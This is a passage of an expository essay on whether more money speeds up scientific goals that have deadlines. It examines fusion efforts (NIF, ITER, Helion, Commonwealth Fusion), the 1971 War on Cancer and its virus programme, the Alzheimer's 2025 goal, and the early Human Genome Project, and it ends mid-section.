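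The experts described several physical problems. Less of the laser's energy reached the capsule than the designers had expected, so the capsule imploded too slowly. The goal was 370 kilometres per second, but above about 300 the shell began to mix into the fuel and the yield fell. The fuel also seemed denser at the poles than elsewhere, a sign that the compression was uneven. The pressure at the centre reached only a third to a half of what ignition required. A thicker shell would mix less but take more energy to drive, and some reviewers doubted that NIF had enough.

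The reviewers worried most about the simulations, which had predicted that the targets would ignite or at least heat themselves substantially. Steven Koonin, then the Department of Energy's under secretary for science, reported in 2011 that the best shots gave only 20% of the predicted yield, even after physicists had adjusted the simulations by hand. Christopher Deeney of NNSA told Physics Today that the campaign's schedule had assumed the simulations would be a good guide to ignition. The deadline was therefore based on simulations that turned out to be wrong, and a bigger budget for that schedule would have paid for more shots at targets that were not going to ignite.

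Several of the people involved objected to having a deadline at all. A second review panel, led by Alvin Trivelpiece, a former director of Oak Ridge laboratory, wrote that a deadline for "experimental discovery science" to reach a given result at a given cost is "often unrealistic!" Physics Today's *Ignition effort may be slowed as Livermore facility misses milestone* (2012) reports that Edward Moses, who ran NIF, agreed that science does not normally work to a schedule. The objection is reasonable, but it came late, because NIF's supporters had all but guaranteed ignition when the machine opened in 2009.

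### Ten more years

By 2016 NNSA was no longer sure that NIF would ever ignite. In a review that May, the agency said the question was "if" the machine could ignite in its existing form and "not when", according to Physics Today's *NIF may never ignite, DOE admits* (2016). It knew of no target design that would guarantee ignition, and aimed to find out by 2020 whether ignition was possible. Stephen Bodner, a former head of laser fusion at the Naval Research Laboratory, considered himself vindicated, having predicted in 1995 that instabilities in the plasma would spoil the symmetry of the implosions.

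That verdict was premature too. In August 2021 a shot released about 70% as much energy as the laser had delivered, and in December 2022, after Livermore had missed its goal for ten years, another passed 100%. The laboratory had repeated that result 11 times by July 2026, according to Kaufman's *‘It’ll take more’*. The 2022 shot yielded 3.15 megajoules. The best so far, in April 2025, yielded 8.6 megajoules, almost three times as much, according to the physicist John Holdren's *Notes on the Recent Hype about Imminence of Commercial Fusion Energy* (Belfer Center, 2024, updated 2026).

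More money might have shortened the ten-year delay. After the deadline passed, NNSA planned to give more than half of NIF's shots to other research, and it asked for $84 million for ignition in 2013, down from $109 million a year. It also had a possible parallel path in direct drive, in which the beams strike the capsule without the gold cylinder. Converting NIF to test that would have cost several hundred million dollars.

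But by 2016 the laboratory had also learned to fire the laser nearly twice as often. If ignition experiments got a little under half of those shots, they had about as many a year as during the campaign. The same laser failed in 2012, when it could already fire at 2 megajoules, and succeeded in 2022. Livermore failed in 2012 mostly because it didn't yet know enough about how to build and drive a target. More shots and better instruments would probably have brought that knowledge sooner, but nobody in 2012 could have said by how many years.

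The deadline may have slowed the work somewhat. The 2012 reviewers described the campaign as "semi-empirical", meaning that the team kept adjusting its shots in the hope of ignition without first resolving why the models were wrong. They wanted a broader physics programme if the approach had not worked by the end of the year. NNSA's 2016 review attributed the failure partly to how the campaign was managed. A team with two years to reach a result has good reason to keep trying for it, even when studying the physics first might produce it sooner.

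### ITER

ITER is a large tokamak under construction in southern France. The United States, Europe and Japan, which did not build such a machine separately in the 1980s, are now paying for it together with China, India, Russia and South Korea. When the members signed their agreement in 2006, they expected a first plasma in 2016 and a construction cost of about €5 billion. The date later moved to 2019 and then to 2025, with tritium experiments to follow in 2035. Those last two dates were still official in December 2021, according to Physics Today's *Investors flock to MIT fusion spinoff* (2021). In 2024 ITER's managers proposed a new plan in which research would start ten years later, in 2034, and tritium experiments in 2039, at an extra cost of about €5 billion.

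Nobody can give a precise total cost for ITER, because the members supply most of the parts themselves instead of paying into a common fund. The European Union has a 45% share and has spent €6.8 billion so far through its ITER agency, according to Fusion for Energy's *Investment in fusion private sector initiatives reaches 13 billion EUR*. If the other members' parts have cost as much in proportion, the total is already about €15 billion, or three times the 2006 estimate without adjusting for inflation.

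Problems in management and construction caused these delays. Plasma physics cannot have caused them directly, since ITER has yet to make a plasma. An outside assessment in 2013 sharply criticised how the organisation made decisions. Later, engineers found defects in sections of the vacuum vessel and in the thermal shields, and had to repair them. Dividing the work among the members makes such problems worse, because factories on three continents make parts that must fit together to within millimetres. A late part from any member can delay the whole project, and extra money from the other members does not make that part arrive sooner.

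ITER is therefore evidence that a sponsor can pay for a machine and still not get it on time. It provides little evidence about whether funding could have overcome the unsolved physics of fusion, which could cause further delays once the machine runs.

### What private investors have paid for

Private companies are now the main test of whether money speeds up fusion. They raised $4.48 billion in the year to July 2026, bringing their total to $14.24 billion, according to World Nuclear News' *Fusion industry raised USD4.5 billion in past year, report says* (2026). The year's figure was the highest in the six years that the Fusion Industry Association has published a count. After inflation, the total is far less than any of the 1976 scenarios that gave an arrival date would have cost, and 56 companies with different designs have shared it.

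The association also asks companies when they expect fusion power on the grid. In 2021, when the industry had raised about $1.8 billion in total, more than two thirds of 35 companies said the 2030s. Physics World's *Private investment in fusion firms jumps by $4.5bn* (2026) reports that 71% of 56 companies expected it by the 2030s in 2026. The expected decade therefore stayed the same while funding rose almost eightfold. That is better than usual for fusion forecasts, which have tended to slip, but a company that is raising money has obvious reasons not to announce a later decade.

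The two companies with the best-known dates have both revised them.

| Milestone | Earlier date | Position in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Helion: net electricity from the Polaris prototype | 2024 | Goal softened to "electricity from fusion" |
| Helion: 50-megawatt power plant | 2028 | Initial operations in 2028; full power in 2029 or 2030 at the earliest |
| Commonwealth: net fusion energy from SPARC | 2025 | 2027 |
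| Commonwealth: power plant | By 2033 | Early 2030s |

Helion, in Washington state, uses magnets to drive two plasmas into each other and aims to recover electricity from the collision. When it announced a $500 million funding round, Helion (2021) gave 2024 as its target for net electricity, meaning more electricity than the machine consumes. Investors had promised another $1.7 billion if it met certain milestones. Its Polaris machine has since run on deuterium and tritium and passed 150 million degrees. But Neuhauser (2026) found, in *Helion quietly shifts goalpost on fusion energy*, that the company has dropped "net electricity" as Polaris's stated goal, saying the term was poorly defined. That reason is hard to accept, because other developers use the term without much trouble. A Helion director told a conference that the company's first power plant would "in no universe" reach its full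 50 megawatts in 2028, the year when Helion had promised to start supplying Microsoft.

Physicists have also questioned whether the design can work at all. Timothée Nicolas calculated in 2026 that a machine like Polaris would probably not produce enough fusion energy to cover its losses. If he is right, no amount of funding will make this design work. Karl Lackner argued that the fuel's ions would not stay much hotter than its electrons in a power plant, as Helion's design requires. Helion replies that it can recover energy far more efficiently than older estimates allow, and before the ions cool. Outsiders cannot easily check this because Helion publishes less than its competitors.

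Commonwealth Fusion Systems, which grew out of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), has had a more ordinary delay. Its founders began in 2018 with a tokamak design and what one of them called "conservative physics". According to MIT News' *MIT and newly formed company launch novel approach to fusion power*, they considered the magnets the main uncertainty, so they planned to develop those first and allowed three years. A stronger magnetic field holds a plasma of the same performance in a much smaller machine. The founders expected SPARC, their demonstration tokamak, to produce about a fifth of ITER's power in 1/65 of the volume.

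The full-size prototype magnet worked in September 2021, about six months behind that plan. It depended on a superconducting tape that had only recently come on the market, after decades of publicly funded research. Private money paid for turning the tape into a working magnet in a few years, but a project with the same funding in 1990 would have had much less to work with. As with the atomic bomb, money also came after the result, with investors putting in $1.8 billion within three months of the test.

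SPARC has gone more slowly since then. In 2018 the company thought SPARC would cost $400 million, and in 2021 it forecast net fusion energy by 2025. By July 2026 the company had raised $4 billion in total. SPARC was about 80% complete, and the company expected net energy in 2027, according to Utility Dive's *Commonwealth Fusion Systems aims to complete demonstration reactor with $1B funding round* (2026). A two-year slip is small for the field, but the company has not moved the power plant's date, so it has less time to learn from SPARC. Its chief executive, Bob Mumgaard, told Gardner of Reuters in April 2026 that SPARC would start in 2027 and that the company would "then immediately" move to building the plant.

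Daniel Jassby, a retired Princeton fusion physicist, thought in 2021 that investors were being badly misled about the timing. The two tokamaks that had used tritium by then had each spent ten years on easier fuels first. Even if Commonwealth's SPARC took half as long, he said, it would not use tritium before 2032. His figure seems to assume a start in about 2027, the date Commonwealth now gives. The company hopes to go from a first plasma to net energy within the same year.

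### Holdren's seventyfold gap

Holdren, who was President Obama's science adviser and has worked on fusion since the 1960s, thinks commercial hopes far exceed the results so far. He starts from a 2023 experiment at the Joint European Torus (JET) in Britain, which he considers the best tokamak performance to date. It produced 69.3 megajoules over six seconds, or about 11.6 megawatts, while 35 megawatts of heating went into the plasma. The ratio of fusion power to heating power, called Q, was therefore 0.33, and it needed to be only three times higher to reach breakeven in the usual sense.

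A power plant has to cover all the electricity it uses, however, and JET drew about 500 megawatts. Neutrons carry 80% of the fusion energy, and Holdren assumes that a plant could turn at most half of that, and 90% of the remaining fusion energy, into electricity. JET's 11.6 megawatts would then yield about 7 megawatts of electricity, roughly a seventieth of what it drew. By the same method, NIF's best shot would return about an eightieth of the electricity it used. A laser plant would also have to fire about ten times a second, while NIF fires perhaps twice a day.

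The figure of 70 is fair for JET, but it exaggerates how far away a newer machine would be. JET's copper magnets used a large part of the 500 megawatts, and superconducting magnets need far less. Holdren also writes that he has not followed fusion closely since January 2017, before Commonwealth existed.

The company's case rests on those magnets and on better modelling. It has tested 13 of SPARC's 18 main magnets and found them nearly identical, according to an article on its own site, *Why CFS is confident we'll demonstrate net fusion energy* (Shankland, 2026). SPARC's designers aim for a Q above 10, so they expect to pass 1 by a wide margin, and they can do so with either a very strong field or a weaker one in H-mode. The company has also published five peer-reviewed papers on the physics of its planned power plant.

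NIF's scientists also had simulations and a margin, and planned their first attempt at about two thirds of the laser's full energy. Commonwealth has stronger evidence for its first goal, because engineers have run more than 150 tokamaks since the 1960s and it can use their data in its models. But those data help less as Q rises, because the plasma supplies more of its own heat. A fifth of the fusion energy stays in the plasma, which provides about a sixth of the plasma's heat at a Q of 1 and about two thirds at a Q of 10. No tokamak has yet run with most of its heat coming from fusion. So SPARC may well pass breakeven on schedule and still run into surprises on the way to the performance a power plant needs.

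SPARC will not generate electricity, nor will it test everything a power plant needs. A plant must breed its own tritium in a "blanket" of lithium around the plasma, which researchers have done only in the laboratory. Its inner parts must also survive years of neutron damage. Commonwealth is sensibly testing blankets while it builds SPARC. Steven Cowley, who directs the Princeton Plasma Physics Laboratory, is confident that a pilot plant could make net electricity by the late 2030s. He expects such plants to need about ten years of testing, which puts a commercial reactor around mid-century, according to TechSpot's *Fusion startups keep promising power plants, the physics still says otherwise* (2026). Holdren would bet against a commercial reactor before 2050.

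Mumgaard says that fusion will take more capital than his company has raised. Holdren worries that too much capital, spent too early, could delay fusion by committing the field to designs that turn out to be dead ends. The variety of private designs offers some protection against that, although Commonwealth alone has received almost 30% of the money. By August 2026 no start-up had reached net energy, and SPARC's first year of operation will be the earliest serious test of how private funding has affected fusion's arrival date.

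## The War on Cancer and the 2025 goal for Alzheimer's disease

Cancer research tests the effect of funding better than fusion does, because in the 1970s the US government provided most of what the programme's sponsors asked for. In 1970 both houses of Congress resolved unanimously that the country should conquer cancer by 1976. The next year the National Cancer Act authorised $1.59 billion over three years. But cancer killed more Americans in 1976 than in 1971, and the death rate kept rising until 1991.

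### A Moon landing for cancer

Mary Lasker, a New York philanthropist, did more than anyone else to bring about the Act. Her husband Albert, who had made his fortune in advertising, taught her how to promote a cause. He died of cancer in 1952. Her lobbying helped raise the budget of the National Cancer Institute (NCI), the government's main agency for cancer research, from $1.75 million in 1946 to $110 million in 1961, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Cancer Wars*. By 1957 the NCI was spending almost half of its budget on testing chemicals as possible drugs. Kenneth Endicott, who first ran that work, predicted that a complete cure was "almost sure to follow".

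In the late 1960s the institute's budget almost stopped growing, and Lasker looked for a new campaign. She found one in *Cure for Cancer: A National Goal* (1968), in which the physician Solomon Garb proposed that the government pursue a cure as it had pursued space flight. According to *Cancer Crusade* (Rettig, 1977), a history of the Act, one lesson Garb drew from the space programme was that money could buy scientific talent.

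On 9 December 1969, less than five months after the first Moon landing, Lasker's allies ran a full-page advertisement in the New York Times telling President Nixon that he could cure cancer. The advertisement, from their Citizens Committee for the Conquest of Cancer, quoted Sidney Farber, a pioneer of drug treatment for childhood leukaemia. Farber thought a cure was very close and that the country lacked only "the will and the kind of money and comprehensive planning" that had gone into Apollo. He had some reason for optimism because drugs had begun to cure children with leukaemia, but by the committee's own count they could cure only 4 of about 200 types of cancer.

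At Lasker's suggestion, Senator Ralph Yarborough set up a panel of 26 consultants under Benno Schmidt, an investment banker. Yarborough remembered experts testifying that $1 billion a year would be enough to find the cause and cure of cancer within a decade. In late 1970 the panel proposed an independent cancer agency modelled on NASA, with a budget of $400 million in fiscal 1972, rising to $1 billion in 1976.

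Nixon took up the cause the following month. According to KFF Health News' *The War on Cancer at 50* (2021), the historian Robin Scheffler thinks Nixon did so partly to take the issue away from Edward Kennedy, a possible rival in the 1972 election. Many scientists opposed a separate agency because they feared it would cut cancer research off from the rest of biology. Under the compromise that Nixon signed on 23 December 1971, the NCI stayed within the National Institutes of Health (NIH) but sent its budget requests directly to the White House.

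### The promise of a cure by 1976

Later accounts disagree about whether Nixon, his advisers or the campaigners promised a cure by 1976. The documents suggest it was the campaigners and Congress. The 1969 advertisement suggested trying to conquer cancer "by America's 200th birthday". Luke Quinn, the lobbyist who wrote it, then got Representative John Rooney to introduce the resolution that named 1976. Yarborough told the Senate that his panel would recommend how to achieve cures for the major cancers by 1976. The panel's formal instructions were vaguer, calling for success "at the earliest possible time", according to the Cancer History Project's *Report of the National Panel of Consultants on the Conquest of Cancer*.

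Congress made the clearest official commitment to the 1976 goal. *The "War on Cancer" at 50* (History News Network, 2021) says that Nixon promised a cure by the bicentennial when he signed the Act, but his main statements on the subject do not support this. In January 1971 he called for an effort like the ones that had split the atom and reached the Moon, but he gave no date. In May he said that more money alone would not be enough, and warned of a wait of "unknown and possibly anguishing duration" (Nixon, 1971, *Statement About Proposed Legislation To Establish a National Cancer Program*). He may have been less careful elsewhere.

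Rooney's resolution took its deadline from a national anniversary, not from the state of the research. It called for whatever funds were necessary, whereas the fusion planners of 1976 at least listed the machines they would need and what each might cost. Rettig notes that nobody in Congress, the NCI or the American Cancer Society called the deadline preposterous, and that scientists kept quiet too.

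### Spiegelman's objection

Scientists openly objected to the comparison with Apollo. Sol Spiegelman, who directed Columbia University's Institute of Cancer Research, said that an all-out effort to cure cancer would be like trying to reach the Moon "without knowing Newton's laws of gravity". He meant that cancer researchers had no comparable theory of what made a cell grow out of control.

Congress heard the same objection from its own staff. McKenzie (1971) wrote in *Federal Support of Cancer Research* that the engineers of the Moon landing had the technology they needed, but nobody knew whether cancer researchers did. Cancer was also many diseases, so a cure for one might not work for another. McKenzie added that too much money could do harm by supporting second-rate projects whose bad data good scientists would then have to correct. But she also thought a lack of funds had been at least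 one major obstacle up to then.

In 1995 Schmidt said that his panel had understood all this, recalling that "we clearly needed fundamental basic research" before anyone could hope to cure such diseases, according to Memorial Sloan Kettering's *Mission Possible?*. Hindsight may have shaped his memory, since the panel's report had promised "extraordinary rewards" from a faster assault. But at least one other member, the leukaemia specialist James Holland, remembered telling Lasker that the country needed more basic science. She "almost exploded", he told Retro Report, and answered that people needed medicine. The panel probably did know that basic research had to come first, and either thought it would not take long or saw that an argument for patience would not win votes.

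### What the institute received

The NCI's budget more than doubled in five years, even after inflation. The table shows its appropriations in millions of dollars, with the last column adjusted for consumer prices. The figures up to 1970 come from McKenzie, and the later ones come from Rettig.

| Fiscal year | Appropriation | In 1971 dollars |
|---|---|---|
| 1961 | 111 | 150 |
| 1967 | 176 | 213 |
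| 1970 | 181 | 189 |
| 1971 | 233 | 233 |
| 1972 | 379 | 367 |
| 1973 | 492 | 449 |
| 1974 | 527 | 433 |
| 1975 | 692 | 521 |
| 1976 | 762 | 542 |
| 1977 | 815 | 545 |

In real terms, the institute had 2.3 times as much funding in 1976 as in 1971, so the National Library of Medicine's description of it as barely keeping up with inflation in the 1970s is too gloomy. Most of the increase came in the first two years. Growth stopped after 1976, and by 1982 inflation had cut the budget's value by about a quarter.

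Congress appropriated about $1.4 billion of the $1.59 billion it had authorised for the first three years. In 1976 the institute got about three quarters of the $1 billion Schmidt's panel had wanted. The other $250 million or so is unlikely to have produced a cure that year.

The increase in cancer funding was partly offset by a real decline in funding for basic biology. Between 1971 and 1976 the budget of the National Institute of General Medical Sciences, the part of NIH most identified with basic biology, grew by only 14% while consumer prices rose by about 40%, so the budget lost almost a fifth of its value. Rettig reports that the cancer campaigners had never intended this and were embarrassed by it. If Spiegelman was right about the missing theory, the government was spending less, after inflation, on some of the research most likely to supply it.

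### The search for a human cancer virus

The NCI tried to copy Apollo's planning as well as its budget. Carl Baker, the NCI's director until 1972, had about 250 scientists meet in forty panels to break the problem into objectives, approaches and projects. The resulting plan filled seven volumes. According to Rettig, it helped officials explain the programme to Congress, but they hardly used it to run the research.

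Planning had more influence on the search for a virus that causes cancer in people. Biologists had known since 1911 that a virus could cause tumours in chickens, and by the 1960s they had found many other viruses that caused tumours in animals. Vaccines had also just brought polio under control faster than most experts expected. In 1964 Congress gave the NCI $10 million for research on cancer viruses. Baker told The Cancer Letter that he and two colleagues then took three weeks off to plan the programme.

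Scheffler, who teaches at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, tells the programme's history in *A Contagious Cause* (2019). He searched medical journals and testimony to Congress for the discovery that had persuaded people to spend so much, but could not find one. In an interview with the Cancer History Project, he compared the programme to a moonshot that built a rocket "for a planet people couldn't agree was even out there". Its managers defended the approach by arguing that people were dying of cancer every minute, so they wanted to prepare for every stage at once, from finding the virus to mass-producing the vaccine. But the later stages all depended on finding a suitable virus, and preparing for them could not ensure that one existed.

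The NCI spent more than $6.5 billion in 2017 dollars on cancer virus research over 15 years, more than the later Human Genome Project cost, according to Medical Xpress (2019). That total probably covers more than the cancer virus programme's own contracts, because the programme's budget for fiscal 1972 was $49 million, or about $290 million in 2017 dollars. Fifteen years at that level would come to only $4.3 billion.

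Many virologists thought the NCI was spending the money badly. *Special Virus Cancer Program*, a news article in *Science* from December 1971, reports that the virus programme used only contracts, whereas most NIH research money went out as grants, for which outside scientists judged competing proposals. Three programme officials each controlled at least as much money as the whole NIH panel that reviewed virology grants. Outside scientists sat on the contract committees, but they often saw the papers only on the morning of the meeting and had to give written reasons for any vote against a contract. One scientist close to the programme thought grants could have produced the same results for a sixth to a tenth of the cost. Most of the critics were anonymous because they feared losing their funding, and some were competing for the same money.

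The pressure to find a human virus also affected what scientists announced. In 1971 three teams working for the programme each claimed to have found one. Rival laboratories soon suspected that the first was a mouse virus contaminating the samples, and that the second, from human tumour cells grown in cats, was a cat virus. The third team announced its virus in direct response to the second team's announcement.

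In 1974 a committee under the geneticist Norton Zinder reviewed the programme for the NCI's advisory board. It agreed that viruses were worth studying but did not accept the goal of a vaccine, because scientists knew too little about how cancer begins for the polio vaccine to be a useful model. The committee was "quite sure" that open competition among more laboratories would have achieved much more with the same money. The NCI tightened its reviews and ended the programme in 1978, without having produced a vaccine.

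### What nobody knew in 1971

In 1971, cancer researchers had not yet discovered that cancer comes from changes to a cell's own genes. Robert Huebner and George Todaro, who ran two branches of the virus programme, had come close in 1969. According to the review *Kirsten Ras oncogene*, they proposed that vertebrates inherit dormant virus genes in all their cells, including an "oncogene" that can turn a cell cancerous when chemicals, radiation or age activate it. They were right that cells already carry genes that can cause cancer, but wrong that those genes came from a virus.

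Michael Bishop, Harold Varmus and their colleagues in San Francisco settled the question in 1976 with the chicken virus known since 1911, which needs only one gene, *src*, to make a cell cancerous. They made a DNA copy of *src* and found that it stuck to matching DNA from healthy birds. The virus had therefore picked up *src* from a chicken at some point, and the original was a normal gene. The discovery earned Bishop and Varmus the Nobel Prize in 1989, and other scientists soon found one such gene after another, according to *Viral oncogenesis in cancer*, a recent review.

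In 1982 several laboratories showed that a gene in a human bladder tumour differed from the healthy version by a single letter of DNA. Biologists also found genes that normally restrain growth, and whose loss helps tumours grow. Most cancers need several such mutations, and the combination varies even between tumours of the same organ. This is why cancer is many diseases, and why a treatment that cures childhood leukaemia may do nothing for a pancreatic tumour.

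Accounts differ on how much credit the virus programme deserves. Scheffler and Aviles (2022) argue in *State planning, cancer vaccine infrastructure, and the origins of the oncogene theory* that it led directly to the oncogene theory, which replaced the programme's own. The programme had paid for a national network of laboratories and materials for studying tumour viruses, and the researchers who used them gradually shifted their attention from the virus to the cell. Scheffler believes these discoveries would have taken "quite a while" longer without the programme. Abir-Am (2020) is less convinced. She points out in *Robin W. Scheffler, A Contagious Cause* that the money came at the expense of other approaches, such as better clinical treatment and research on environmental causes. A virologist quoted in *Science* in 1971 thought the field would have been almost as far along without most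 of the contracts.

The programme surely deserves some of the credit, because it made tumour viruses much easier to study, and they turned out to be the best tool for finding cancer genes. The critics' strongest evidence shows that the NCI could have bought more research for the same money, which doesn't mean the money bought nothing. But no planner could have scheduled the 1976 result, since it contradicted the theory behind the programme.

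New treatments came decades later. Biologists first found the *abl* gene in a virus that causes leukaemia in mice, then found that a damaged version drives chronic myeloid leukaemia in people. Imatinib, a pill that blocks the protein made by the damaged gene, reached American patients in 2001. Five-year survival for that leukaemia has risen from 22% in the mid-1970s to about 70%. Researchers found the *KRAS* gene mutated in human tumours in 1982, but regulators approved no drug against it until 2021, because its protein has almost no pocket for a drug to bind to. The discovery about *KRAS* therefore took about twice as long to yield a drug as the one about *abl*, because of chemistry that nobody could have known in 1971.

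Vaccines against cancer-causing viruses eventually arrived, although not the ones the programme had been looking for. Hepatitis B causes liver cancer, and some human papillomaviruses cause cervical cancer. In 1978 the NCI's new director asked a group of scientists to assess the field. Baruch Blumberg, who had discovered the hepatitis B virus, argued for a vaccine. As Scheffler tells it, David Baltimore, who like Blumberg was a Nobel laureate, replied that even preventing every case of liver cancer in Africa would not meet their mandate to deal with cancer in the United States. The first hepatitis B vaccine won American approval in 1981, and the first papillomavirus vaccine in 2006. Cervical cancer fell by 65% between 2012 and 2019 among American women in their early twenties, who were the first to get the papillomavirus vaccine as girls.

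Research on tumour viruses also gave biologists the tools to study retroviruses, which copy their genes from RNA into DNA. HIV, identified in 1983, is a retrovirus.

### Death rates

The best-known verdict on the first fifteen years is *Progress against Cancer?* (1986), by the biostatistician John Bailar and the epidemiologist Elaine Smith. They calculated that the US death rate from cancer, adjusted for the ageing of the population, had risen from 170 per 100,000 people in 1962 to 185 in 1982. They concluded that the country was losing the war by this measure and should move money from treatment to prevention.

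The NCI's supporters preferred to cite survival after diagnosis, which had improved. Bailar and Smith distrusted that measure because earlier diagnosis can improve it without anyone living longer. If a doctor finds a tumour two years earlier but the patient dies on the same day as before, measured survival rises by two years. Death rates avoid this problem, but they respond slowly. Many people who died of lung cancer in 1982 had started smoking before 1950, which no research programme of the 1970s could have changed.

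The U.S. cancer death rate peaked in 1991 and has since fallen by about 34%. In *Cancer Statistics, 2026*, the American Cancer Society estimated that the decline had prevented 4.8 million deaths by 2023. It reported that 70% of patients now live at least five years after diagnosis, compared with about half in the mid-1970s, but still expected about 626,000 Americans to die of cancer in 2026.

Most of the improvement came from prevention and screening rather than new treatments. In *Estimation of Cancer Deaths Averted From Prevention, Screening, and Treatment Efforts* (2024), Katrina Goddard and colleagues at the NCI estimated that prevention, screening and treatment together averted 5.9 million deaths from five common cancers between 1975 and 2020, and that prevention and screening accounted for 80% of them.

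| Cancer | Deaths prevented, 1975–2020 | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Lung | 3.45 million | Less smoking (98%) |
| Breast | 1.03 million | Treatment (75%) |
| Colon and rectum | 940,000 | Screening and removal of growths (79%) |
| Prostate | 360,000 | Screening (56%) |
| Cervix | 160,000 | Screening (100%) |

The study leaves out leukaemias and lymphomas, where drugs have done best, so it understates what treatment has achieved overall. Even so, by far the largest gain came from reduced smoking, whose dangers were already known in 1971. The Surgeon General had warned in 1964 that smoking caused lung cancer, and Schmidt's panel reported that ending smoking would eliminate about 15% of all cancer deaths. Otis Brawley, then chief medical officer of the American Cancer Society, told Retro Report that the 1964 warning may have done more for the decline than the National Cancer Act. Spending on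 campaigns against smoking might have brought this gain sooner, without any new discovery in biology.

### The end of suffering and death by 2015

In February 2003 the NCI's director, Andrew von Eschenbach, set another dated goal, to eliminate suffering and death from cancer by 2015, though he did not promise to cure every cancer. He expected doctors to prevent some and control the rest as chronic illnesses, as imatinib had begun to do for one leukaemia.

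Von Eschenbach had much better reasons for optimism than the campaigners of 1969. Biologists now understood the basic mechanism of cancer, and Congress had just doubled the NIH budget over five years. But in 2015 cancer killed about 596,000 Americans. The death rate had fallen by about a sixth since 2003, which was progress but far short of the goal.

After 2003 the NCI's budget lost about 16% of its value to inflation, so a lack of money could explain part of the shortfall. Biology seems to be a bigger reason. Drugs that block one mutated protein often work for months and then fail, because a large tumour usually contains a few cells with a further mutation that makes them resistant. In cancer, scientists also learned from the theory how many separate problems remained, whereas Spiegelman's comparison suggests that only engineering would be left once they had the theory.

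### Alzheimer's disease by 2025

The United States set a similar deadline for Alzheimer's disease in 2012. The first goal of its new national plan was to "prevent and effectively treat Alzheimer's disease by 2025". Scientists advising the government thought this would take at least $2 billion a year in federal research money, compared with the about $450 million NIH had spent in 2011. A 2014 law copied the National Cancer Act by requiring NIH to tell the president and Congress each year what it needed to meet the goal.

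Annual spending on Alzheimer's research passed the recommended $2 billion only in 2019 and reached about $3.8 billion by 2024 (the later figures also count related dementias). That left six years at the recommended level before the 2025 deadline, and a new drug usually takes more than ten years to get from the laboratory to approval.

By 2025 the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had approved three antibodies that remove amyloid, a protein that forms clumps in the brains of people with Alzheimer's. The table compares how fast patients declined on each drug and on a placebo over about 18 months.

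| Antibody | FDA approval | Slowing of decline | Patients with brain swelling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aducanumab | 2021 | 22% in one trial, none in another | 35% |
| Lecanemab | 2023 | 27% | 13% |
| Donanemab | 2024 | 29% | 24% |

Most of the swelling showed up only on scans, but a few patients died of it or of bleeding in the brain. The maker of aducanumab withdrew it in 2024. In the trial of lecanemab, patients on the drug got worse by 1.21 points on an 18-point scale of memory and daily functioning, compared with 1.66 points for those on the placebo. Many doctors doubt that patients or their families would notice a difference of 0.45 points. Supporters reply that the benefit may grow beyond the 18 months the trial lasted. Patients on the drug still declined, so these drugs treat the disease "effectively" only in a weak sense.

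They also provide little evidence of what the extra federal money achieved. Lecanemab was already in human trials when the government set its goal, and drug companies paid for the large trials of all three. The federal money has probably done more for research that had not produced an approved drug by 2025 and for better ways of detecting the disease. The FDA cleared the first blood test for signs of amyloid in the brain in May 2025.

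Some researchers blame the slow progress on how funders divided the money. In 1992, John Hardy and Gerald Higgins proposed the amyloid hypothesis, that a build-up of the protein amyloid starts the disease and causes the rest of the damage. Sharon Begley reported for STAT in 2019 that scientists with other ideas had struggled for decades to get grants, publish papers or raise money for companies. In *Science* in 2022, Charles Piller found that about half of that year's federal Alzheimer's funding, or $1.6 billion, went to projects that mentioned amyloid.

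The funders still had good reasons to favour amyloid. Rare inherited mutations that increase its production cause Alzheimer's in middle age, and a mutation found in Icelanders that reduces it protects against the disease. The first drugs to slow the decline at all targeted amyloid. Other approaches have not done better so far. Semaglutide, a diabetes and weight-loss drug that some researchers hoped would protect the brain, failed to slow Alzheimer's in two large trials that reported in November 2025. The critics are probably right that the money would have been better spent on more parallel paths, but nobody can say that one of them would have succeeded by 2025.

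By the end of 2025, no drug had been shown to prevent Alzheimer's. About 7.2 million Americans over 65 had the disease, up from 5.2 million in 2012, mostly because the population had aged. At any given age, the risk of dementia in Europe and North America had been falling by about 13% a decade since the late 1980s, perhaps because of better education and healthier hearts. Some cases were being prevented without a new drug, as some lung cancers were when fewer people smoked. In October 2024, fifteen months before the deadline, a law extended the national plan to 2035.

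## The Human Genome Project

In 1990 the US government planned for the Human Genome Project to read the complete sequence of human DNA in about 15 years, at about $200 million a year, or $3 billion in all. Scientists announced the finished sequence in April 2003, two years early, and the American share had cost about $2.7 billion.

DNA is a long chain of four chemical units, written as the letters A, C, G and T. One copy of the human genome has about 3 billion of them, and sequencing it means finding their order. NIH and the Department of Energy (DOE) ran the American effort together. *Understanding Our Genetic Inheritance* (1990), their first joint plan for the project, conceded that existing technology was not adequate for the job. So this programme also started without something it needed, which was mainly a cheaper way to sequence DNA.

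### Three billion letters at two dollars each

Biologists had known how to sequence DNA since the 1970s. In Frederick Sanger's method, a chemist makes many partial copies of a stretch of DNA, each ending at a random point on a labelled letter. Sorting the copies by length puts these last letters in order, so a machine can read the sequence. Each reading covers about 500 letters. By 1990 laboratories had read about 5 million letters of human DNA this way, in scattered pieces that made up less than 0.2% of the genome.

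The rest of the genome required more of the same work. Managers could measure progress by counting the DNA letters sequenced, whereas cancer researchers never had a comparable measure. They could also divide the genome among laboratories, since a team reading chromosome 22 did not need to wait for a team reading chromosome 7. Twenty centres in six countries eventually shared the sequencing.

The difficulty was the amount of DNA to sequence. According to NIH and DOE, one person with one of the best machines could finish about 2,000 letters a day, so the whole genome would have taken about 6,000 years at 250 working days a year. Four hundred people with a machine each could have done it in 15 years. But finished sequence cost $2 to $5 a letter, or $6 billion to $15 billion for the genome, and the budget also had to cover mapping, computing and the genomes of several other species. *Human Genome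 Research*, a later government account, also says that the technology of about 1990 could have sequenced the genome, but at an unacceptable cost and over too long a time.

The planners would not start sequencing anything as large as a whole chromosome until the cost fell to 50 cents a letter. They set five-year goals for cheaper methods and for maps of the chromosomes, and admitted that it was "by no means certain" that improving the existing machines would be enough. The fusion planners of 1976 had also made each step depend on earlier results, but they needed good results from plasma experiments, whereas the genome planners needed a further drop in a cost that was already falling.

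### From map to sequence

A machine could read only about 500 letters of DNA at a time, so the project had to put millions of short readings in the right order. It did this in four steps.

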